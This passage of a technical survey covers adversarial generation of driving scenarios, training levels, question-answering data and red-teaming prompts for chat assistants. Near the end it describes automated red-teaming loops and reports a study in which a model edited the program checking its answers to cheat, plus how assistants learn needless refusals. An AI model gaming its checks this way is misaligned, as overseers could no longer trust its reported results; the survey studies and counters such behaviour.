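To avoid retraining the adversary for every new penalty weight, SAGE trains just two networks. One gives the adversarial reward a weight of 0.9 and realism 0.1, and the other has the weights the other way round. To get a trade-off in between, SAGE averages their parameters:

$$\theta(\lambda)=(1-\lambda)\,\theta_{\text{real}}+\lambda\,\theta_{\text{adv}}$$

The blended network proposes paths, and SAGE picks the one with the best score under the chosen weights.

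Averaging the parameters of two networks usually produces a useless third one. Nie and colleagues explain with a simplified case why it can work here. Suppose each of the two rewards has its own best parameter setting and falls with the squared distance from it, at the same rate for both. For a user who gives the adversarial reward a weight μ, the best parameters then lie on the straight line between the two settings, a fraction μ of the way from the realistic end. The two experts sit at 0.1 and 0.9 on that line, so the right blend is

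$$\lambda=\frac{\mu-0.1}{0.8}$$

Equal weights require λ = 0.5, and a weight of 0.3 requires λ = 0.25. Real networks are not this simple, but both experts start from the same pretrained network and probably stay close to it. At equal weights, the blended network caused collisions in 50.4% of scenarios, with a behavioural penalty of 0.48. A network trained separately for one fixed trade-off caused collisions in 50.7%, with a penalty of 0.44, so blending performs almost as well.

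### Collision rates and realism scores

Nie and colleagues compared SAGE with several other generators. A rule-based generator bends the other vehicle's path towards the tested car's route. CAT (2023) uses the same pretrained network as SAGE and picks the proposed path most likely to cause a collision. AdvTrajOpt (2022) shifts the recorded path step by step, using the same kind of search as a PGD attack on an image. SEAL (2025) scores paths with a network that predicts how close a collision would be and how far the tested car would have to deviate.

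The table gives the percentage of scenarios that ended in a collision with the tested car, for two kinds of car. The recorded car repeats its original path regardless of what happens around it, while the car driven by the learned policy can react. The last two columns give average penalties from the tests with the recorded car, and lower penalties are better.

| Generator | Collisions, recorded car | Collisions, learned policy | Behavioural penalty | Line-crossing penalty |
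|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rule-based | 100.0 | 65.6 | 2.80 | 7.72 |
| CAT | 94.9 | 30.3 | 8.94 | 9.08 |
| AdvTrajOpt | 70.5 | 19.4 | 4.50 | 10.16 |
| SEAL | 63.9 | 31.4 | 3.02 | 11.61 |
| SAGE, realism only | 16.3 | 11.2 | 0.33 | 0.95 |
| SAGE, equal weights | 50.4 | 13.7 | 0.48 | 0.95 |
| SAGE, collisions only | 76.2 | 28.4 | 1.43 | 1.08 |

By the published formula, a car going straight at constant speed already has a behavioural penalty of 0.21, so SAGE's most realistic setting is close to the minimum. SAGE's most aggressive setting caused fewer collisions than CAT against a car replaying its recorded trajectory. CAT's lead shrank to two percentage points against the learned policy and was ten points against a simple car-following model. Against a rule-based driver that predicts collisions and slows down, SAGE caused slightly more collisions than CAT (19.8% to 18.2%).

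The realism comparison is biased towards SAGE, because SAGE trained on the penalty that the team used for scoring, and CAT and SEAL did not. But the penalty does not explain most of SAGE's advantage. Removing it raised the behavioural score only from 1.43 to 1.97, and removing the map rules raised it only to 1.58, both far below CAT's 8.94. Either the penalty or the map rules may be enough alone, or the fine-tuning may keep the paths realistic in some other way.

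SAGE did worse than CAT on a separate measure, the Wasserstein distance between generated and recorded speeds. The distance was 7.2 for CAT, 8.1 for SAGE's most aggressive setting and 9.3 for its most realistic one. Nie and colleagues suggest that SAGE finds coherent scenarios that are rare in the data, but that would not explain why the distance was greatest at the setting that caused the fewest collisions. A low penalty for harsh driving evidently does not guarantee that generated traffic resembles real traffic.

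### Policies trained on the scenarios

The team then trained driving policies by reinforcement learning on 300 recorded scenes and tested them on 70 others. In SAGE's version, the chance that a scene contained an attacker rose from 10% to 90% during the first half of training, and the attackers gradually became more aggressive. The table gives percentages.

| Trained on | Collisions, recorded traffic | Route completed, recorded traffic | Collisions, SAGE's attackers | Collisions, CAT's attackers | Collisions, rule-based attackers |
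|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAGE | 16 | 77 | 31 | 31 | 33 |
| CAT | 18 | 67 | 37 | 30 | 39 |
| Rule-based attackers | 13 | 63 | 33 | 35 | 29 |
| Recorded traffic only | 23 | 72 | 44 | 45 | 46 |

Training against any of the adversaries reduced collisions, both in ordinary traffic and under attack, and each policy did best against the attackers it had trained with. The policy trained on rule-based attackers had the fewest collisions in ordinary traffic, but it drove a third more slowly than the one trained without an adversary and completed less of its route. The CAT-trained policy was a fifth slower. SAGE's policy was slightly faster than the one trained without an adversary, which supports the team's view that improbable attacks make a policy overcautious.

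This is still indirect evidence for realism. SAGE's gradual schedule may explain part of the result, and the team removed the realism penalty only when testing the generator, not when training a driving policy. With 70 test scenes, each scene accounts for 1.4 percentage points, so the difference between 16% and 18% means little. The ordinary traffic comes from real recordings, but the policies drove through it in a simulator.

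### ADV-0: an adversary tied to a traffic model

*Preference-Guided Adversarial Policy Optimization for Long-Tail Robust Driving* (2026) presents ADV-0, partly from the same group. Its adversary tries to lower J, the driving policy's total reward, which counts progress and staying on the road as well as avoiding collisions. A KL limit keeps the adversary near the pretrained traffic model. Its best strategy is therefore the one derived earlier for a KL penalty, which here multiplies each path's probability under that model by e^(−J/τ). Here τ is a temperature that plays the role of β, not a filter's threshold.

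To save time, ADV-0 estimates J for the candidate paths instead of simulating every one. It lays each path over the policy's most recent paths in the same scene and checks for overlap and lost progress. In a test with 32 candidates per scene, this estimate picked the actual worst one 61% of the time. Attacks chosen for their effect on the whole reward caused failures without a collision in 21% of cases, compared with 8% for attacks chosen only for collisions.

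A temperature of 0.1 gave the best driving policies. At lower temperatures the adversary always chose the worst case and overwhelmed the policy early in training, and at 5.0 it was hardly better than random traffic. Even 0.1 is low if the estimates are on the same scale as the reported rewards, which run from about 0 to 50. A path that lowers the reward by one more point would then be about 22,000 times as likely to be chosen, so the limited set of candidates would have to provide most of the restraint on the adversary.

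Training with ADV-0 reduced crashes in ordinary driving as well as in scenes with attackers. Averaged over six reinforcement-learning algorithms, policies trained with ADV-0 crashed in 15.9% of ordinary recorded scenes, compared with 18.3% for CAT and 20.9% with no adversary. Across five test sets, four of them with attackers, the average crash rates were 24.0% for ADV-0, 27.9% for CAT and 32.0% with no adversary. The ADV-0 average was 25.8% when the adversary did not keep learning.

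To test on real data, the team searched the Waymo recordings for risky scenes, such as those in which two vehicles came within 0.4 seconds of a collision. With traffic that could react, the ADV-0 policy had near misses in 63% of these scenes, compared with 83% for CAT and 90% with no adversary. It also spent less time in situations that required emergency braking. However, near misses exclude collisions, which the comparison does not list. The test shows that the policy copes with real traffic patterns, but it also ran in the simulator, so it does not cover real sensors or roads.

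The paper offers a theoretical guarantee as well. Performance in the real world is at least the performance under attack, minus a term that grows with the KL divergence between the adversary and the traffic model:

$$J_{\text{real}}\;\ge\;J_{\text{adv}}-\frac{\gamma\sqrt2\,V_{\max}}{1-\gamma}\sqrt{\mathrm{KL}}$$

V_max is the highest value a policy can achieve, and γ is the discount factor, which makes later rewards count for less. With γ at 0.99, a common choice, a divergence of 0.01 nats makes the subtracted term 14 times V_max, so the guarantee is too loose to be useful. The ablations vary the temperature, the reward estimate and the choice of training pairs but always keep the KL limit, so they do not show how much the policy gains from realism.

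### ScenGE: scenarios planned by a language model

In *Adversarial Generation and Collaborative Evolution of Safety-Critical Scenarios for Autonomous Vehicles*, Liu, Guo and colleagues (2025) keep scenarios realistic by giving a language model traffic regulations, driving test questions and 14 typical patterns of events before a crash. The model generates one threat, such as a pedestrian stepping out from behind a lorry. Their system, ScenGE, then searches for paths that make four background vehicles block the tested car's view or escape route, with a smoothness term to prevent jerky movement. The signs of the terms in the printed objective are reversed, which would push the vehicles away and reward jerky movement, so the team presumably ran a different version.

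ScenGE's scenarios caused collisions 82.0% of the time. Without the smoothness term, the rate fell to 80.2% and the vehicles moved in visibly unstable ways, so in this case realism did not reduce the adversary's effectiveness. Adjusting six vehicles instead of four also lowered the rate, to 78.1%. The team suspects the resulting chaos was easier to avoid and made the tested policy drive more cautiously.

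A policy trained on ScenGE's scenarios collided in 3.1% of scenes on unseen routes, compared with 4.3% for ChatScene, an earlier generator based on a language model, and 13.5% to 21.6% for four others. On 140 real street scenes chosen for hidden risks, the trained policy's path was 21.7% closer to the human driver's than the original policy's was. This is weaker evidence than a drop in collisions, because the policy was responding to recorded images and could not affect what happened next. Both tests use risky scenes, so they do not show whether the policy became overcautious in ordinary traffic. As in SAGE, the ablation covers the generator but not the trained policy.

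Thirty licensed drivers watched 40 videos of ScenGE's scenarios and rated their plausibility at 4.8 out of 5 on average. They did not rate scenarios from other methods, so the score is hard to compare, but it measures realism more directly than limits on acceleration do.

### When a better discriminator changes the reward

Handwritten limits miss many kinds of strange driving, and a discriminator could learn to catch them. Konstantinidis, Sackmann and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Efficient and Robust Behavior Models for Multi-Agent Driving Simulation*, use one to train realistic traffic, with no adversary trying to cause failures. At each step, a simulated vehicle receives the reward

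$$\tilde r=\log D-\log(1-D)$$

For an ideal discriminator, this reward is the log of the density ratio p/q. The discriminator usually recognises simulated driving, so the average reward is negative. A vehicle's simulation ends when it crashes or leaves the road, so crashing early can increase its total reward. Suppose the average is −2 per step, which corresponds to a discriminator score of about 0.12. Ignoring discounting, a full run of 50 steps then earns −100, while a run that crashes at step 5 earns −10.

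In earlier work, the team added a constant of 5 to every reward. The average step is then worth +3, and the full run earns 150, compared with 15 for the crash. But the discriminator keeps improving, which can make the driving worse. If the average reward before the constant is added falls to −6, each step is worth −1, and crashing again earns a higher total than completing the run.

The remedy is to recalculate the constant in every round of training:

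$$c=\tilde r_{\text{target}}-\tilde r_{\text{mean}}$$

With a target of 9, the constant is 11 when the average is −2 and 15 when it is −6. In the team's earlier traffic model, this change cut the share of vehicles that collided from 1.09% to 0.67% on one dataset and from 1.38% to 0.70% on another. The vehicles' final positions were slightly closer to the recorded ones on the first dataset but further away on the second. Raising the target improved both safety and realism up to a point, after which the vehicles became safer but less realistic. The target needs tuning, as the best values were 9 for one dataset and 33 for the other.

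This problem would be worse for an adversary with such a reward, because colliding early would both earn the adversarial reward and end the realism penalties. The moving constant would correct that, but not a change in the gap between the log ratios of ordinary and strange paths. Suppose an ordinary path has a log ratio of −1 and a strange one −3, and the strange path raises the target model's loss by 3. With β = 1, the strange path earns more reward, because the gain of 3 exceeds the extra penalty of 2. If a sharper discriminator doubles both log ratios, the extra penalty becomes 4 and the ordinary path earns more. Adding a constant to both log ratios doesn't change this, so the designer would have to rescale them or adjust β as the discriminator improves.

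*Preference-Guided Adversarial Policy Optimization for Long-Tail Robust Driving* includes an adversary that learns partly from a discriminator. With one reinforcement-learning algorithm, policies trained against this adversary crashed in 29.1% of scenes, compared with 25.5% for ADV-0 and 34.4% with no adversary. The comparison with ADV-0 does not isolate the value of a learned realism reward, because the discriminator also favored attacks that worked and the two adversaries learned by different methods.

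### Levels chosen for difficulty

Reinforcement-learning researchers apply the same idea to whole environments, such as mazes and racetracks, which they call levels. An adversary that minimises the agent's reward would build mazes with no exit. In *Emergent Complexity and Zero-shot Transfer via Unsupervised Environment Design*, Dennis, Jaques and colleagues (2020) instead reward the adversary for regret, the difference between the best achievable reward and the agent's own. A maze with no exit has zero regret because no agent could do better. They estimate the best achievable reward with a second agent that trains on the same levels. The driving generators above have no comparable check for collisions that no driver could avoid.

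An agent can learn the wrong lesson even from solvable levels if hard ones are too common in training. *Grounding Aleatoric Uncertainty for Unsupervised Environment Design* (Jiang et al., 2022) analyses this problem. It arises when the agent can't observe something that matters and must rely on how often that thing occurred in training.

Suppose a car is on a road that may have invisible ice. Driving fast earns 10 on a dry road and −50 on an icy one, while driving slowly always earns 5. The car skids slightly at the start on 80% of icy roads and 10% of dry ones. In the real world 5% of roads are icy, but a curriculum that favours hard levels raises this to 50%. The table shows what a perfectly rational agent would conclude at each rate.

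| | Real roads, 5% icy | Curriculum, 50% icy |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of ice after no skid | 1% | 18% |
| Average reward for driving fast after no skid | 9.3 | −0.9 |
| Chance of ice after a skid | 30% | 89% |
| Average reward for driving fast after a skid | −7.8 | −43.3 |

On real roads the agent should drive fast unless it has skidded, but the agent trained on the curriculum always drives slowly. It learned correctly from its training levels, and each of those levels could occur in reality, so a filter that checked levels one at a time would miss the fault. If the agent could see the ice, the curriculum would not cause this problem, because the best action on each road would not depend on how common ice is.

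Returning to the real frequencies would remove the bias, but also the benefit of practising on hard levels. Jiang and colleagues' method, SAMPLR, keeps the curriculum but changes what the agent learns from it. At each step, SAMPLR computes how likely each hidden state would be, given the agent's observations so far, if hidden conditions had their real frequencies. It draws a hidden state from that distribution, simulates the agent's action there, and trains the agent on the result. If the car had not skidded, the simulated road would be icy 1% of the time, even on a level the curriculum had made icy. The agent still gets far more practice with skids than it would on real roads.

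Jiang and colleagues prove that this preserves the policy that is best under the real frequencies, and their experiments support it, including one in a racing game with invisible ice. The method needs a simulator that can start from any state and a good estimate of the real frequencies, both of which are easier to get for a game than for traffic.

A driving policy cannot directly observe other drivers' intentions, much as it cannot directly observe ice. If nine out of ten training scenes contain an attacker, it is reasonable for the policy to drive cautiously around every car, which may be why the policies trained on CAT and on rule-based attackers drove so slowly. However, SAGE's policy met attackers just as often by the end of its training and did not slow down, so the frequency of attackers cannot fully explain the slow driving.

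In *DRED*, Garcin and colleagues (2024) consider a designer who has a limited set of levels and no formula for their distribution. An agent trained only on those levels may memorise them. The team shows that, for a common type of agent, choosing levels where the agent predicts its future reward badly reduces how much information its internal features carry about which level it is in. But this only reorders the existing levels. Methods that generate new levels can shift the training distribution considerably, and the team finds that agents trained on the shifted distribution do poorly on unseen levels.

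Suppose the exit is on the mossy side of the maze in 80% of the original levels. A generator that places moss and exits at random lowers this to 50%, so an agent trained on its mazes learns to ignore a useful clue. Each generated maze may look reasonable, but the correlation between moss and exits is lost.

DRED trains a variational autoencoder on the given levels. This generative model compresses each level into a short list of numbers and rebuilds it. DRED makes new levels by blending the compressed versions of existing ones, then favours those that the agent finds hard to predict. The autoencoder keeps the new levels close to the data, much as the pretrained traffic model does in ADV-0, and DRED searches for hard levels only among those the autoencoder produces. On unseen levels, DRED's agents did significantly better than agents trained only on the given levels, with or without a preference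 for hard ones, and better than agents whose level generators had no such model.

SAMPLR lets the training levels drift from the real distribution and corrects what the agent learns from them, so it can use levels that are very rare in reality, provided the designer knows how rare they are. DRED needs only a sample of levels, but its autoencoder can reproduce only the relationships in that sample, so blending levels that have no icy roads will not produce any.

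## Generated text and tasks for language models

Text can be realistic in one way and unrealistic in another. Kaushik, Kiela and colleagues (2021), in *On the Efficacy of Adversarial Data Collection for Question Answering*, paid people to write questions that a model would get wrong. One person asked for the number one digit less than the largest number in the passage. That question is fluent and may have an answer, but hardly any user would ask it. Bartolo and colleagues (2021), in *Improving Question Answering Model Robustness with Synthetic Adversarial Data Generation*, trained a model to write questions, and it produced "Who replaced John Simm as the Tenth Doctor?" A *Doctor Who* fan might well type that, but it has no right answer because Simm played the Master, not the Doctor.

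"In distribution" can mean that a text is fluent, that it resembles what users write, or that it has a definite answer. Fluency is the easiest to measure, because a language model can assign a probability to any text. Measuring resemblance requires a sample of real messages, and checking the answer requires a person, a program or a source document.

### Questions that people write to fool a model

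In the first large experiments, people wrote the adversarial examples. Kaushik and colleagues randomly assigned 741 question writers to three groups, all working from the same Wikipedia passages. Two groups earned a bonus for each question that fooled a language model (BERT for one group, ELECTRA for the other), and the third wrote questions without a model.

The team then built training sets of about 11,300 questions, with the same number of questions per passage in each set. One contained only questions that had fooled BERT, another was a random sample of everything the BERT group wrote, and the last came from the group without a model. The table shows the percentage of answers from a third model, RoBERTa, that exactly matched the reference answer after training on each set.

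| Test questions | Trained on questions that fooled BERT | Trained on a random sample from the BERT group | Trained on ordinary questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written to fool RoBERTa | 21.9 | 21.3 | 12.8 |
| Arithmetic about a passage (DROP) | 34.1 | 38.1 | 24.4 |
| Biomedical (BioASQ) | 35.6 | 40.4 | 41.3 |
| News (NewsQA) | 33.8 | 39.5 | 44.0 |
| Trivia (TriviaQA) | 37.0 | 43.3 | 47.0 |

Training on adversarial questions helped models answer other adversarial questions, including those in DROP, which were also written against a model. On most other tests, it worked less well than training on ordinary questions. For BERT, training on ordinary questions gave significantly better results on nine of 12 outside datasets, with a gap of more than ten points on six.

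Questions that fooled BERT were also mostly worse training data than the random sample. Kaushik and colleagues conclude that trying to fool a model matters more than succeeding. Wrong answers may also explain the result. Other workers checked only about a fifth of the questions, so some may have fooled BERT because the writer's answer was wrong, and selecting only the questions that fooled it would concentrate those errors.

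The mix of questions also changed. In test sets of 1,130 questions each, 148 of the ordinary writers' questions began with "when", compared with 50 of the questions that fooled BERT. Workers probably asked fewer questions about dates because BERT answered them well. Each remaining question may be natural, so a filter that checks questions one at a time would miss the shift.

In *Analyzing Dynamic Adversarial Training Data in the Limit*, Wallace, Williams and colleagues (2021) suspected that a single round of data collection was not enough. Their model had to decide whether a statement follows from a paragraph. In each of 20 rounds, workers wrote 550 statements about the same ten paragraphs, trying to fool the model, which the team retrained after every round. Other groups of workers wrote against a fixed model or without one.

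Their checks were much stricter. At least three other people labelled each statement without seeing the writer's label, and the team kept it only if all three, or four out of five, agreed. This removed 37% of the statements written against the updated model and 30% of the ordinary ones.

For the first four rounds, training on ordinary statements produced a better model than training on adversarial statements, which were written to fool the updated model. After 20 rounds, the model trained on adversarial statements reached 84.4% on a test set written by experts, with 26% fewer errors than the model trained on ordinary statements. People scored 93.2%. The adversarial statements cost about twice as much each, but they were more varied and revealed less about the label. A model that saw only the statement, without the paragraph, guessed the label correctly for 69.7% of the adversarial statements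 and 75.4% of the ordinary ones.

However, the expert test set covered the same ten paragraphs. On two outside datasets, adding the new data barely changed accuracy with any of the three methods. Wallace and colleagues therefore agree with the earlier study that adversarial questions do not reliably help on unfamiliar material. They also found that, with enough rounds and careful checking, such data can improve accuracy on familiar material more than ordinary data does.

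### Synthetic questions and their filters

Human adversaries are expensive, so Bartolo and colleagues trained a language model to imitate them. Their system picks a likely answer in a passage and then writes a question for it. When they trained the question writer only on adversarial questions, 77% of a sample of 30 were valid. Most of the others were well formed but did not fit the intended answer. Adding ordinary questions to the training data raised that share to 93%.

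The team compared several ways to clean the output. The table gives F1 scores for a model trained only on the synthetic questions. F1 gives partial credit for overlapping words.

| Filter | Questions left | Ordinary test questions | Questions written to fool RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 566,730 | 82.6 | 32.8 |
| Question writer's confidence | 566,725 | 83.1 | 34.8 |
| Confidence in the chosen answer | 362,281 | 82.4 | 36.5 |
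| Six models all give the intended answer | 250,188 | 86.2 | 40.3 |
| Relabelling by the six models | 528,694 | 87.0 | 44.6 |
| Relabelling and confidence in the answer | 380,785 | 87.0 | 45.9 |

Requiring six models to agree helped much more than either confidence score. But this filter discards every question that any model gets wrong, which will include many of the hard ones. Relabelling keeps the intended answer if at least five models give it. Otherwise it substitutes an answer that at least two models share, and it discards the question only if no two agree. Many of the questions the agreement filter rejected evidently had a usable answer other than the intended one. Relabelling cannot help when several models make the same mistake.

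The final model was trained on about 315,000 synthetic questions and then on human-written ones, both ordinary and adversarial. Crowd workers fooled it 8.8% of the time, compared with 17.6% for a model trained without the synthetic questions. It also improved on most of the 12 outside datasets, perhaps because the mixture kept plenty of ordinary questions. Adding 1.5 million synthetic questions about other passages raised the crowd workers' success rate to 12.3%.

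### Generators of test inputs for safety training

Developers of chat assistants use a similar loop to find misbehaviour before users do. A generator writes a message, the assistant replies, and a classifier scores how bad the reply is. Reinforcement learning rewards the generator more for messages that get worse replies, as scored by the classifier. The developers then train the assistant on these messages paired with good replies.

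A typical reward for a message x is

$$r(x)=s(x)-\beta\log\frac{\pi(x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(x)}-g(x)+n(x)$$

where s is the classifier's score from 0 to 1, π is the probability that the generator writes x, and π_ref is the probability under a reference language model, usually the generator before this training. The second term is the KL penalty, and the last two are a penalty for gibberish, g, and a reward for novelty, n.

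With only the first two terms, the ideal generator multiplies each message's reference probability by e^(s/β), as derived earlier for a KL penalty. Suppose one in 1,000 messages from the reference model gets a bad reply and scores 1, and the rest score 0. The middle column below shows how often the ideal generator's messages get a bad reply. Scores vary in practice, so the last column compares two equally natural messages that score 0.9 and 0.8.

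| β | Messages that get a bad reply | How much more often the 0.9 message appears |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.3% | 1.1 times |
| 0.2 | 13% | 1.6 times |
| 0.1 | 96% | 2.7 times |
| 0.02 | Almost 100% | 148 times |

Lowering β from 0.2 to 0.1 greatly increases success and only slightly reduces variety. Lowering it further to 0.02 barely increases success and makes the generator repeat whichever outputs score slightly higher. In real training, the generator can lose variety sooner, because once it has found one successful pattern, it gets little reward for exploring others.

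The gibberish penalty is needed when β is low, since strange strings may cause errors in the assistant or the classifier that no user's message would. The penalty can be based on a low average probability per word or on the output of a classifier trained on broken text. Neither measure is enough alone. For example, a language model can assign a high probability to a repeated phrase. The novelty reward compares each message with earlier ones, by wording or by meaning. This reward is another reason to use the gibberish penalty, because random strings resemble no earlier message.

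Liu and Sun (2023), in *End-to-end Adversarial Sample Generation for Data Augmentation*, describe a generator that changes 10% to 15% of the words in a sentence. Its loss penalises too many changes, replacements far in meaning from the original words, and ungrammatical word combinations. The target model, BERT, trains on both original and altered sentences, with less weight on the altered ones. On ordinary test data, it gained 1 point in classifying film reviews, 4 in recognising duplicate questions, and 0.1 in judging whether one sentence follows from another. The last task suits this method least, because changing one word can easily change the right answer.

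A KL penalty can fail to prevent bad behaviour even when that behaviour is obvious. In *Right in the Right Way*, Damani, Puri and colleagues (2026) tested this on a model that solves arithmetic puzzles and can cheat by editing the program that checks its answer. The model cheated more than 96% of the time at each KL weight they tried (0, 0.001 and 0.01). They suggest that a cheating answer can reuse most of the words and local patterns of an honest one, so its KL divergence stays low. In a story-writing test, a stronger penalty kept the stories closer to human ones but limited the gain in quality. Neither experiment used a generator of safety tests, but the same weakness would let such a generator change the requests in its messages while keeping the wording ordinary.

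Classifier mistakes are a separate problem. If one message in 1,000 gets a bad reply and another one in 1,000 gets a harmless reply that the classifier wrongly scores as 1, the ideal generator produces both kinds of message equally often. Changing β affects how many of these messages it produces but not their proportions. Training the assistant to avoid the harmless replies then makes it needlessly cautious, so someone has to check the replies as well as the messages.

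Correctly labelled examples can have the same effect if the training mix is wrong. Suppose a phrase appears in 90% of the harmful requests that the generator finds and in 1% of harmless ones. If half of the training requests are harmful, 99% of those containing the phrase are harmful. If only one in 1,000 real requests is harmful, that share falls to 8%. An assistant that learned to refuse whenever it saw the phrase would usually be right in training, but about 92% of the real requests it refused for that reason would be harmless.

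When a generator loses variety, more of its harmful requests share the same phrases, and the assistant is more likely to learn to refuse any request that contains them. A tight KL penalty reduces that risk but does not correct the proportion of harmful requests in the training data. A more direct remedy is to add harmless requests with the same phrases and train the assistant to answer them. Developers can then measure refusals on a separate set of harmless requests each time they change the generator, because an assistant that refuses everything would look perfectly safe if it were tested only on harmful ones.

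### Models that set their own problems

Language models can also write their own training problems in mathematics, coding and general reasoning. One copy of a model, usually called the challenger, acts as the adversary, and another, the solver, acts as the target model. Some systems use a single model for both roles.

The simplest reward for the adversary is the target model's failure rate. This reward is highest for problems the target model never solves, and the easiest way to write one is to leave out necessary information or supply a wrong answer key. A valid but difficult problem that the target model sometimes solves gets a lower reward.

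The target model also learns very little from such problems. These systems train it by sampling several answers and comparing each answer's reward with the group's average. If four of eight answers are correct, those four score 0.5 above average and the others 0.5 below, so training can favour the correct ones. If all eight are wrong, every reward equals the average and the model learns nothing. A wrong answer key does more damage, because training then rewards any answer that happens to match it.

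*Absolute Zero* (2025) limits its adversary to coding tasks. A computer can check these by running the program, which is not possible in most subjects. A task that does not run never reaches the target model, and the computer supplies the right answer to each task that does.

Huang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *R-Zero*, therefore reward uncertainty instead of failure. Their system has no answer key. It samples ten answers to each problem and treats the most common one as correct. If that answer has a share p̂, the adversary's reward is

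$$1-2\left|\hat p-\tfrac12\right|$$

minus a penalty for resembling other problems in the same batch. The reward is 1 when five of the ten answers agree and 0.2 when nine do. The system then keeps only problems on which three to seven answers agree. If fewer agree, the problem may be ambiguous or the majority answer wrong.

This reward measures agreement rather than solvability. A problem with two possible readings earns the full reward and passes the filter if the target model splits evenly between them. A problem that the model always gets wrong in the same way looks easy.

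Even so, R-Zero raised a small model's average mathematics score from 42.6 to 49.1 in three rounds. Questions from an adversary without this training raised it only to 45.0. The table shows what happened when Huang, Yu and colleagues removed parts of the system.

| System | Mathematics | General reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Model before training | 42.6 | 26.3 |
| R-Zero | 49.1 | 31.2 |
| No penalty for repetition | 45.8 | 28.7 |
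| No filter on agreement | 47.4 | 26.7 |

Without the filter, the mathematics score still rose by almost five points, but the gain in general reasoning nearly disappeared. Removing the repetition penalty reduced the mathematics gain more than removing the filter did. Variety and answerability both mattered, even though the adversary's reward already favoured problems of medium difficulty.

The mathematics score fell to 46.5 after a fourth round, and the smallest model tested peaked after one. *SPICE* (Liu, Jin and colleagues, 2025) reports that the accuracy of R-Zero's majority answers drops from 79% to 63%. As the problems get harder, the model increasingly trains on its own mistakes.

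SPICE gives the adversary a document that the target model cannot see. The adversary generates a question and takes the answer from the document, so the answer key no longer depends on the target model's own answers. For a document about the sizes and distances of the Sun and Moon, a question from early in training was about the Moon's diameter. A later question described another planet whose moon exactly covers its star, and the target model had to work out the distance to the star by comparing apparent sizes.

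SPICE's reward depends on how much the target model's success varies over eight answers. The table compares it with a reward for failure.

| Correct answers out of eight | Reward for failure | SPICE's reward |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 0.04 |
| 1 | 0.88 | 0.37 |
| 2 | 0.75 | 0.82 |
| 4 | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| 6 | 0.25 | 0.82 |
| 8 | 0.00 | 0.04 |

Liu, Jin and colleagues compared rewards while keeping the documents. Before training, the model averaged 35.8 across mathematics and general reasoning. Rewarding failure raised the average to 40.7, rewarding any problem the model sometimes solved raised it to 41.4, R-Zero's reward to 43.6, and SPICE's own to 44.9. In a separate comparison, removing the documents lowered the score from 43.9 to 40.7. The choice of reward therefore made about as much difference as the documents did, and good answer keys did not make up for a reward that favoured failure.

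The choice of documents also determined which distribution the problems came from. Mathematical documents alone gave scores of 53.4 in mathematics and 29.8 in general reasoning, while general documents alone gave 44.4 and 37.0. Using both gave 50.6 and 35.0, the best overall average. A document keeps the adversary near a subject, much as a KL penalty keeps it near a style of writing. But an answer taken from a document can still be wrong, and the question may be impossible to answer without the document.

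Training the adversary also helped. SPICE scored 44.9, compared with 43.0 when a much larger model wrote the questions but was not updated during training. As SPICE's adversary trained, the success rate of a fixed copy of the target model fell from 55% to 35%.

*Guided Self-Evolving LLMs with Minimal Human Supervision* (2025) uses a few human-written problems instead of documents, so it needs far less material than SPICE. It gives the adversary some of these problems as examples and trains the target model on problems of medium difficulty, both human-written and generated. The examples can show the adversary what a good problem looks like, but they don't guarantee that a new problem has a correct answer.

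Medium difficulty is only a rough guide to what a problem will teach. *Self-Evolving Visual Agent via Margin Reward* (2026), which trains a model to use tools when it examines images, criticises R-Zero's reward because a problem can confuse the model without needing a tool. A designer who wants to teach a particular skill may therefore have to reward problems for requiring that skill.

*J-Zero* (Chu, Jeon and colleagues, 2026) extends the method to tasks such as writing and advice, which have no single correct answer. A judge model scores the target model's answers, and the adversary earns more when the scores are low. This would reward impossible tasks, so the system then keeps only the tasks on which the scores vary most. If every answer to an impossible task scores badly, the task is discarded. The adversary also has a repetition penalty, a format check and a KL penalty. AdaSolver similarly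 combines a reward for difficulty with a later filter that removes tasks too hard to be useful.

The judge also learns during training. Some of its training pairs rank the target model's answer above the adversary's answer to the same task. Others rank an answer assembled from smaller subtasks above one written in a single attempt. An outside model agreed with the second kind of ranking only 21% of the time in the first round, but about 70% to 80% of the time later.

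J-Zero kept improving through ten rounds, while R-Zero peaked after two in the same comparison. The table gives average scores for the smaller of the two main models.

| System | Tasks with checkable answers | Open-ended tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Model before training | 44.9 | 9.6 |
| R-Zero | 49.6 | 12.7 |
| J-Zero with a fixed judge | 52.7 | 16.4 |
| J-Zero | 54.4 | 20.8 |

Training with the fixed judge produced gains for three rounds and then stopped, which suggests that the judge could no longer distinguish good answers from better ones. J-Zero with a fixed judge still beat R-Zero on both kinds of task. This may be partly because the judge began as an existing model of human preferences, which provides outside information that R-Zero lacks. Chu and colleagues tested only models with up to 8 billion parameters, so the results may not carry over to much larger ones.

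### Discriminators that learn the easy difference

A discriminator for text will use whatever difference from human writing is easiest to find, even one as unimportant as the blurry specks in generated characters. Damani and colleagues reduce this problem by checking correctness separately. Their reward for an answer y is

$$R(y)=\mathbf{1}[y\ \text{passes the check}]\times D(\varphi(y))$$

where D is the discriminator's score and φ selects the features that the discriminator sees. An answer that fails the check earns nothing, however human it looks, so the discriminator's score matters only for answers that pass. The discriminator therefore needs to train only on human answers and on generated answers that pass the check. If it also trained on failures, it could separate many generated answers from human ones by their errors and learn little about how correct answers differ.

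Multiplying the check result by the discriminator score also works better than adding them when the check is flawed. In the arithmetic puzzles, suppose a model that edits the checking program passes but gets a discriminator score of 0.05, while an honest correct answer gets 0.5. If a pass counts as 1, adding gives a reward of 1.05 for cheating and 1.5 for honesty, so cheating still gets 70% of the honest reward. Multiplying gives 0.05 and 0.5, so cheating gets only 10%.

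With this reward the model cheated about 1% of the time, and its true accuracy rose from 20% to 60%. Cheating increased briefly early in training, then fell, probably because it became common enough for the discriminator to recognise. The reward worked even though a tenth of the example solutions contained cheating. When the task was to repair faulty programs, accuracy rose from 50% to 65% and the changes stayed about as small as human ones. A model rewarded only for passing the tests tended to rewrite the whole program.

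Checking correctness first removes only one easy difference between generated and human text. The human program repairs in the dataset came without written reasoning, so the model's reasoning was removed before the discriminator saw its program. In story writing, a discriminator that read whole stories relied heavily on their length, so the length of generated stories swung widely during training. Replacing each story with a short description of its plot, style and tone made training steadier and raised the quality score.

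The same design could suit an adversary that writes training problems. The system would first check each problem's stated answer with a solver or against a source document, and the discriminator would then compare only the problems that passed with real ones. The discriminator would still need a well-chosen description of each problem, because it cannot penalise unrealistic features that the description omits.

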